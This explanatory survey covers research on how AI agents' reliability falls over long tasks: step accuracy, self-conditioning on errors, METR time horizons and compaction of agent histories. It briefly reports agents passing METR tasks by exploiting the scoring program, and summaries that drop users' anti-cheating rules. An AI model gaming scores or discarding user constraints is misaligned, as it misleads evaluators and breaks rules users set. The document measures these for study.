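The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, running each model 100 times. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant step accuracy of 0.99, its task accuracy after 15 turns would have been 86%. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, a difference that testing only the first turn would not have shown.

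Testing each skill separately would have been just as misleading. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, but much faster when they had to look up the number and update the total in the same turn.

Turn accuracy also fell as the run went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found a similar pattern with puzzles in which a model has to find the moves that turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves. At a constant step accuracy it should have solved about 47% of those that needed 30, but it solved 34%. The researchers propose that the error rate at step d is ε + kd, where ε is the initial rate and k is the increase per step. The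 chance of m correct steps is then at most

exp(−mε − km(m + 1)/2).

With ε = 0.02 and k = 0.001, the expression reproduces both GPT-4o results. Predicted accuracy falls to 50% after 22 steps, compared with 34 if the error rate stayed at 2%. Across twelve models working without tools, accuracy fell to 50% after 19 to 31 moves. However, the researchers inferred these error rates from the overall results, and puzzles that need more moves may also be harder to search. With tools, the models solved 76% to 94% of the puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% without them, so an agent that can run a program may avoid much of this decline.

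Models can complete much longer runs without an error. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. The model made 196 tool calls in sequence and had to copy four large numbers correctly from each call to the next. At a step accuracy of 0.99, 14% of runs would succeed. With one provider, 34 runs produced a code and 21 of those codes were right, which corresponds to a constant step accuracy of about 0.9975.

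Another 71 sessions with that provider produced no code, though some were development runs that the researchers aborted. Nearly half of the 71 stopped within the first 24 calls, whereas only about a fifth would have done so if the risk of stopping were constant. Several of the longer runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation. The failures were therefore concentrated at certain points, contrary to the assumption that every step carries the same independent risk. The same model's success rate also fell sharply when the scaffold removed its earlier reasoning from the context.

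### Errors in the history

Accuracy could fall during a run because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is correct, the longer context caused the drop. Every version had the same number of earlier turns, so any further drop as the share of wrong answers rises must come from the errors.

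Both effects appeared. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial level, although larger models lost less, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) remained almost perfect. But even these three became less accurate as the researchers put more errors into the history. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to the way a language model learns to produce likely continuations of a text, since a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

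Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking mode on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did not lower accuracy. The paper also suggests that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees.

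Other remedies had mixed results. Gemma 3 models, which were not trained as thinking models, still showed self-conditioning when prompted to write out their steps. Asking models to recheck the total every turn helped some of them at first, but it used up the context window faster, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new mistakes while rechecking. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older.

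Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to make new errors, but an agent can also carry an old error forward while doing everything else correctly. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, showed this with Qwen3-8B, again without reasoning. The model numbered each record in a series as it processed them, and made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. But when Serval raised one number in the model's history by ten, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. In 20 further runs, a reminder of the correct number before each message fixed the problem within two steps.

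The error rate also depended on which part of the task Serval measured. The model made no numbering errors, but its error rate at recognising records it had seen before rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. A single value of p would hide this difference. Inherited errors are common in more realistic work as well. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) attributed 52% of GPT-5.4's failures in long data-analysis sessions to problems specific to long work, such as losing track of the current state of the analysis. Across the models, the largest group of these failures were turns that were correct in themselves but relied on a wrong earlier result.

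In the running-sum task, a scaffold can fully correct an agent's mistakes by correcting its history, because the running total exists only in the conversation. If a mistake has also changed a file or a database, correcting only the history can make the agent less accurate. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, paused runs at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 take over. With the original history, these models got 50% of the next few values right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong value saved, the figure fell to 44%. With a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% right, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content.

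### How many steps fit into one answer

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn. They looked for the largest number at which it still gave the right total at least 80% of the time. When models had to answer without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't manage more than six. Models that could reason first did far better:

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
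|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Both would appear perfect on an ordinary test of single additions. But each model received all the words at once and had to give only one answer, so the figures do not show that GPT-5 could complete 2,176 turns as an agent. The models also date from 2025. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without reasoning, and the best could reliably follow a chain of five or six look-ups. The task is different, but the limit is close to the one Sinha and colleagues found for models that could not reason first.

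### The effect of context length alone

A longer context can lower accuracy even if it contains no errors and the model can still find everything it needs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question in ordinary test problems. They first checked whether the model could repeat the original information word for word. With 30,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B could do this for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24%.

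To test whether the irrelevant text was distracting the model, the researchers replaced it with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. They then blocked the model from attending to the added tokens, so the only remaining change was the greater distance between the information and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 86% to 67% on GSM8K maths problems and from 97% to 47% on simple sums of three variables.

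The larger commercial models were usually more robust. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. A Claude model lost 68 points on MMLU and scored below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it may have failed to answer in the expected format.

Irrelevant text can also affect one part of a task much more than another. In Serval's record-keeping task, a block of unrelated text before each step caused numbering errors in all 20 runs, although the model had made none without it. The text had no clear effect on how well the model processed the current record. A short question about processing one record would therefore not have revealed the problem.

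Shortening the context can restore some of the lost accuracy. Du and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to copy out the relevant information and then answer from that copy in a new, short prompt. When the original prompt contained about 26,000 tokens of irrelevant text, this raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 67%. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports that accuracy in 100-turn dialogues collapsed within about 20 turns when models kept the full history, but not when they received a verified summary of the current state instead. Because the full history included the models' own earlier replies, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of length from that of past errors. Compaction also replaces the history with a summary, but without a guarantee that the summary is correct.

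It is unclear how much length alone affects current models. Du and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and 30,000 tokens would fill only a small part of a current context window. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which asks models to write code for working 3D scenes, the scores of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra fell as the number of stages increased. GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, although the drop was smaller when the model ran in Codex. But each extra stage adds work as well as text. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to give these models the same questions with different amounts of filler, as Du and colleagues did, and let them reason before answering.

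## How success falls as real tasks get longer

The step-accuracy formula p^t needs a count of steps, but nobody can say in advance how many steps it takes to fix a bug or speed up a program. METR instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate. It is not the time the agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

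### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

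1. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks. The length t of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. For 21 tasks without usable human times, the researchers estimated the length.
2. An agent attempts each task about eight times. (METR now uses six runs.)
3. The researchers score each run as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, the pass mark is a level that represents human performance.
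4. They fit a logistic curve to the agent's success rates, using the logarithm of human time because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours:

P = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of its decline.

5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. At t = h, the logarithms cancel and P is one half.

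With natural logarithms, the same curve is P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which statisticians call log-logistic. If h is 110 minutes, roughly the value for OpenAI's o3, and β is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that take 27.5 minutes and on 20% of those that take 440 minutes.

The human times also have weaknesses. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and the method ignores the time people spent on failed attempts. The people were also new to the code. On some of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and that the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times better than the staff's. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

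The parts of a long task also have to depend on one another. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### A constant risk of failure

In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve for the same data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the risk of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work is the same however far the agent has got. Success then declines with length like the radioactivity of a sample:

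S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task of length t, and T₅₀, the 50% time horizon, is the agent's half-life. This is p^t again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Since there is only one number to fit, the 50% horizon determines all the others. For the 80% horizon, set 0.8 = 2^(−T₈₀/T₅₀) and take logarithms:

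T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322.

So the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, not three. Ord considered the gap small enough to be noise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data he used. Later results make that harder to believe. In August 2025, METR's values for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 5.5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's published runs, including those on a larger suite of 228 tasks. The fitted curves are log-logistic, so each one's 80% horizon can be calculated from T₅₀/T₈₀ = 4^(1/β). The last three rows of the table use these fits, which differ somewhat from METR's official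 ones.

| Model | 50% horizon (min) | 80% horizon (min) | 80% horizon at constant risk (min) | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 15 | 19 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 25 | 44 | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 52 | 95 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 | 129 | 331 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 | 67 | 214 | 9.8 |

The ratio varies considerably even on one suite. Among the ten strongest models Zhao fitted on the larger suite, it ranges from 4.0 for Gemini 3 Pro to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. But in every case the agents fail more of the shorter tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict from their 50% horizons.

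### A risk that seems to fall

The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines and patients survive, adds a second number to allow for this:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1). If k = 1, the rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If k is above 1, the rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. If k is below 1, the rate is highest at the start and then falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

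In February 2026, Ord changed his mind. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports Weibull fits to METR's data in which k was significantly below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6. Newer models had a lower risk of failure throughout a task, but k had changed little. For the people who attempted the tasks, k was about 0.37. People would therefore do better than agents with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones.

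The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% horizon but a large effect far from it. The next table shows the task lengths each curve implies for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Success rate | Constant risk | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 80% | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 21 minutes |
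| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 20% | 4.6 hours | 8.1 hours | 11.3 hours |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves nearly agree at 80%, where there are data to check them, but differ by a factor of almost four at 99%. In the fits that Ord discusses, they differ by a factor of 20. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data. He therefore calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain".

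### Constant risk in two groups of tasks

Even if the Weibull curve fits perfectly, a k below 1 does not show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. METR observes each task at only one length, and the two-hour tasks are not the first halves of the four-hour tasks. Some tasks of the same length are also much harder for an agent than others. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 paper that averaging over such tasks would make the risk of failure appear to fall.

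Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. On the easy tasks, the agent has a half-life of eight hours, which means a constant 8% risk of failure per hour. On the hard tasks, it has a half-life of one hour, which means a constant 50% risk per hour.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk per hour since the previous row |
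|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 10% |
| 16 hours | 25% | almost 0% | 12.5% | 8% |

The average risk falls from 29% an hour to 8% because hard tasks account for more than a third of the successes at one hour and almost none at eight hours, which brings the average closer to the risk on easy tasks. A researcher who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that the risk on a given task falls.

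Zhao proves this more generally. If a log-logistic curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk, would produce exactly the same curve. A mixture of tasks with rising risk can also produce it, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Collecting more tasks would make the curve more precise without showing which explanation is right.

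### What repeated runs can show

Running the agent several times on each task can distinguish the two explanations, because they give the same success rates for single runs but different rates for pairs of runs. In the example, the chance that two runs of the same two-hour task both succeed is 0.84 × 0.84, or 71%, on easy tasks and 0.25 × 0.25, or 6%, on hard ones, which averages to 38%. If all two-hour tasks were instead equally difficult and the risk really fell during a task, with the same average success rates as before, the chance would be 0.55 × 0.55, or 30%.

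Single runs on four-hour tasks also succeed 38% of the time, because if the risk is constant, completing a two-hour task twice exposes the agent to the same total risk as completing a four-hour task of the same kind once. This holds for each group, so it also holds for the average, whatever the mix of groups. If the risk falls during a task, the later hours are safer than the early ones, so a single run must be more than twice as long to be as risky as the two shorter runs. If the risk rises, a single run less than twice as long is equally risky. With a Weibull curve for each task, the single run must be 2^(1/k) times as long.

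Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, covering 33 models on the original suite and 20 on the larger one, and found no convincing sign of falling risk. No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, but this does not rule out falling risk.

For some of the strongest models, the results suggested the opposite. Runs launched together can fail together, for example because a server breaks, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. On the original suite, all five of the strongest models had intervals entirely below 1, which indicates rising risk. GPT-5's estimate of 0.30 gives a factor of 1.2, where constant risk would give 2. Zhao also cites a separate analysis by Merlet Echavarría, in which the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was, on average across models, about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. Constant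 risk would make it four times shorter, so this result also suggests rising risk.

These estimates are so low because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. According to METR, a GPT-5 agent always succeeds on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always fails on another third. If the agent had a 50% chance of succeeding at each of these tasks, all six runs of a task would end the same way only about 3% of the time.

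This result could mean that GPT-5 becomes more error-prone the longer it works, or that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. The first reading assumes that a four-hour task is like a two-hour task continued for another two hours, which nobody can check when each task is observed at only one length. On the second reading, a four-hour task may contain an idea that the agent cannot come up with at all, so the agent fails every time, whatever its risk per minute. Zhao accepts both readings. The analysis also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length and that the log-logistic curve is right.

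The result also depends on the tasks. On the larger suite, intervals from different batches were below 1 for three of the five strong models that had enough data. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times and used all pairs of runs, none of the ten models had an interval below 1. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants wrote the code and did much of the mathematics, with the author checking the results. The basic argument about pairs is easy to verify by hand, but the evidence for a rising risk is more tentative.

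To settle the question, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths. The running-sum experiment did this with an artificial task, and accuracy per turn fell as the task got longer, partly because of self-conditioning. For realistic work, Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on nested parts of one task and planting errors along the way.

### Where the measurements stand

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Few of those tasks are long enough for such an agent to fail, and the curves of recent models are nearly flat at the long end. If a model's curve is as flat as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, succeeding on 45% of 16-hour tasks gives it a 50% horizon of about 11.5 hours, while succeeding on 85% gives it one of about 280 hours. A change in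 the scores on a few long tasks can therefore multiply the estimated horizon.

Cheating can cause such a change. Agents sometimes get a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, so METR searches the runs for this and has several people review suspicious ones. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the agent had cheated.

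On 20 November 2026, METR published an assessment titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand, from The Information, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

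The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did much worse on the judgment tasks. They designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore describes tasks with a checkable answer, and length alone does not explain the gap between those tasks and open-ended ones.

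Success rates on everyday work are lower than a horizon of that length would suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents inside the company succeeded on 46% of research tasks requiring two to four hours of human work in October, and on 35% of those requiring four to eight hours. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. If the risk of failure were constant, doubling the task length would have cut October's 46% to 21%, so success again falls more slowly than Ord's original formula predicts. One likely reason is that the tasks vary in difficulty. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

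Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to estimate 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap comes from whose working times are used, since experts who know the work may be up to ten times faster than the newcomers whose times METR uses. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four. The remaining gap may come from the extrapolation as well as from messier work, because Naam doesn't compare the company data with METR's own measurements of the same models.

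### From short tasks to long ones

Time horizons are most reliable within the range of task lengths tested. If an agent's 50% horizon falls well inside that range, and a company's tasks resemble those in the suite, the curve gives a reasonable estimate of how many tasks of a given length the agent will complete. The 80% horizon is less certain but still usable, because METR measures it directly. For recent models it may be anywhere from a quarter to a tenth of the 50% horizon, so the 50% figure cannot replace it.

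Extrapolating from short tasks alone is much riskier. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and nobody has tested it on longer ones. Its 50% horizon would be about an hour and a half if its risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, but nearly five hours if its success rate fell as gradually with task length as that of Claude Opus 4.6. Testing it on some tasks of two or three hours would narrow this range far more than adding more half-hour tasks.

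Extrapolating to or from a 99% success rate is unsound. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could determine the result. Curves that fit equally well around 50% give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 4 to 20. A company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred has to measure the failure rate on its own tasks.

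Running the agent on the actual task also helps at lower success rates, because the result is evidence about what kind of task it is. In the two-group example, an agent has a 55% chance of completing a two-hour task. Its chance of completing the task on a second attempt is 71% if the first attempt succeeded and 35% if it failed.

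## What is kept and lost when an agent's history is summarised

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of some current benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, more than many context windows can hold. Once the scaffold compacts the history, the agent has to work from what is left. In the experiments so far, the strongest models complete nearly as many tasks after compaction, but the rules a user set at the start often disappear.

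### How compaction works

Salle and colleagues used OpenCode, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. Its default form of compaction has four steps.

1. After each model turn, the scaffold compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold. Most scaffolds set the threshold at 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. At the threshold, the scaffold asks the model to summarise the conversation. The prompt asks what the model has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing, what comes next and which technical decisions matter. It also asks for "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".
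3. The scaffold starts a new context with the system prompt (the fixed instructions that open every context), the summary and an instruction to continue. The rest of the history is gone, including the user's first message.
4. The agent carries on until it reaches the threshold again. The next summary covers the previous summary and the work since then, so a detail that one summary omits can return only if the agent comes across it somewhere else.

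Scaffolds differ in the third step. Belcak and colleagues' scaffold also carries over the original task, including any rules in it.

There are several variants:

- Clearing old tool outputs. OpenCode can keep roughly the latest 40,000 tokens of tool results and replace older ones with a placeholder. The names and arguments of the old calls remain. The scaffold still asks for a summary when the context reaches the threshold.
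- Saving the history to disk. The scaffold writes the full history to a file before compacting, and the summary includes the file's location. The agent can then recover any detail, but only if it thinks to look, as with other retrieved memory.
- Removing old reasoning. The scaffold deletes the model's earlier reasoning before asking for the summary.
- Using a smaller model. A cheaper model writes the summary, and the main model continues from it.

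Writing a summary also takes time. *COMEM* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by having a small separate model summarise the history in the background every few steps. Meanwhile, the agent works from the last finished summary and a word-for-word record of the steps since then. The paper reports 1.4 times better latency on SWE-bench Verified than with the full history, with most of the performance preserved.

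### Task success with short contexts

To test whether agents need long contexts, Belcak and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with their full history and then with smaller and smaller context limits. When the limit was 16,000 tokens, for example, the scaffold prompted the model for a summary at 12,000. They also tested single-action compaction, which starts a new context after every action.

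The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on four of the six benchmarks of multi-step work. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 bug reports about code in nine programming languages. FRAMES has 824 questions, each requiring information from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles.

| Benchmark | Model | Full history | 48K limit | 32K limit | 24K limit | 16K limit | One action per context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
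| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.0 | 73.6 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 82.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 64.3 | – |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 77.7 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.2 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 50.6 | 48.3 | 51.8 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
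| FRAMES | Claude Opus 4.5 | 81.0 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 79.6 | – |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.2 | 88.7 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 87.1 | – |

The other two benchmarks, τ²-bench and BFCLv3, test tool use over several user turns. For these tests, the researchers lowered the limit to 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, and no score fell by more than 1.1 points.

These results are weaker evidence about compaction than they look, because many of the runs were short. With its full history, GPT-5.6 Sol typically used only 18,000 tokens on a SWE-bench Verified task. At the 48K limit, more than half the runs on that benchmark needed no summary, and even at 16K the typical run needed one or two. Compacting after every action is a much harder test. Under that test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.0 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 points lower on Terminal-Bench (three of the 89 tasks) than with its full history, while Claude Opus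 4.5 scored slightly higher.

FRAMES is the only one of the six benchmarks on which every limit lowered both models' scores. One possible reason is that an agent fixing a bug saves its work in files, whereas an agent answering a FRAMES question has its evidence only in the conversation. If the summary omits a fact, the agent has to find the source article again.

Weaker models' scores fell more. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified at the 16K limit, mostly because it wrote so much that it had little room to make progress between summaries. Step 3.7 Flash fell from 70.0% to 56.6%, but Qwen 3.6 27B lost only 3.6 points.

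Belcak and colleagues also ran seven benchmarks with long documents. They saved the input as files that the agent could search, instead of putting it all in the prompt. On AA-LCR, which has 100 questions about sets of documents averaging 100,000 tokens, this raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 65% to 84% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 82% to 83%. On LongBench v2, which has 503 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by 0.4 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose by 1.8.

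Compaction had little to do with these gains, since most runs needed at most one summary. The agents did well because they read only the passages they needed. Some of the comparisons were also uneven. The inputs in RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval tasks, were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, too long to fit in Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token context window.

### Tasks that need every line

Reading selectively works when the answer depends on a few passages. Salle and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a GPT-5 agent that compacted its context. The agent scored 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a collection of documents for an answer, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input.

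Belcak and colleagues describe a simple case in which compaction must eventually fail. An agent uses a tool to toss a coin and may later have to report the result of any toss. A summary of limited length cannot hold an unlimited number of results. They propose keeping the whole record in a file that the agent can search. This would work well for a question about a single toss, such as toss 412, but to answer a question about all the tosses, the agent would have to go through the entire file, perhaps by writing a program.

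### Task success after many summaries

Salle and colleagues tested compaction on longer work, using a few tasks from each of three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent replicates a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it gets a program it can run but not read, and must write source code that behaves the same way. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to train a small language model to do better on a given test.

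The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At 160,000, GPT-5.4 wrote about 15 summaries per run, GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 and Claude Opus 4.6 about five. At 380,000, none averaged more than two.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with context windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same at every threshold. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, but its ProgramBench scores stayed flat. The results for PostTrainBench varied too much to support a conclusion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reached the threshold on any task.

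No variant of compaction clearly beat the default summary. On PaperBench, saving the full history to disk made little difference to the two models with large context windows, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Removing old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt the other two models. Summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, were good enough for Claude Opus 4.6, but they lowered GPT-5.4's score to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's to 0.18. A small summariser that works with one model may therefore not work with another.

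The experiment had only two runs per task and setting, and the scores exclude runs that failed to produce a valid submission, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, GPT-5.4's results show that an agent's history can be summarised many times without an obvious loss of task success.

Salle and colleagues think the benchmarks make this easy, and call them "compaction-friendly", because the goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and most of the agent's progress is in files it can read again. A standing constraint, by contrast, may exist only in the message where the user stated it.

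### Rules that drop out of the summary

ProgramBench has three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The rules are in the first user message, which OpenCode discards at the first compaction. To see how long the rules lasted, Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for each one.

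On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, despite an explicit request for constraints in the summary prompt. One of the researchers labelled 110 of the summaries without seeing Sonnet's labels, and mostly agreed with them. Where they disagreed, Sonnet had usually marked a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

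| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one rule | Average number of rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

Because the models differ so much, the averages describe none of them well. About 69% of the rules survived the first summary. If every rule had the same chance of surviving each later summary, only about 3% would be left after ten. The actual figure was about 36%, probably because some models keep restating the rules while others lose them almost at once. Claude Opus 4.6 also compacts less often than the GPT models, so it wrote fewer of the late summaries. Part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 may therefore be due to a change in which models wrote the summaries.

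GPT-5.4's task scores did not depend on the compaction threshold, yet its summaries left out more than half the rules on average. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. A rule against using the internet, for example, does not help the agent write the next function. Belcak and colleagues likewise found that the best summaries for task success are briefs for the work ahead rather than balanced accounts of the past. They recommend including the task almost word for word, which would also preserve any rules stated in the task.

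### Rules from real users

Rules in a benchmark are few and uniform, so Salle and colleagues also examined SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions between people and agents. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, from 44 sessions that included a compaction. A model then judged whether the next summary preserved each one.

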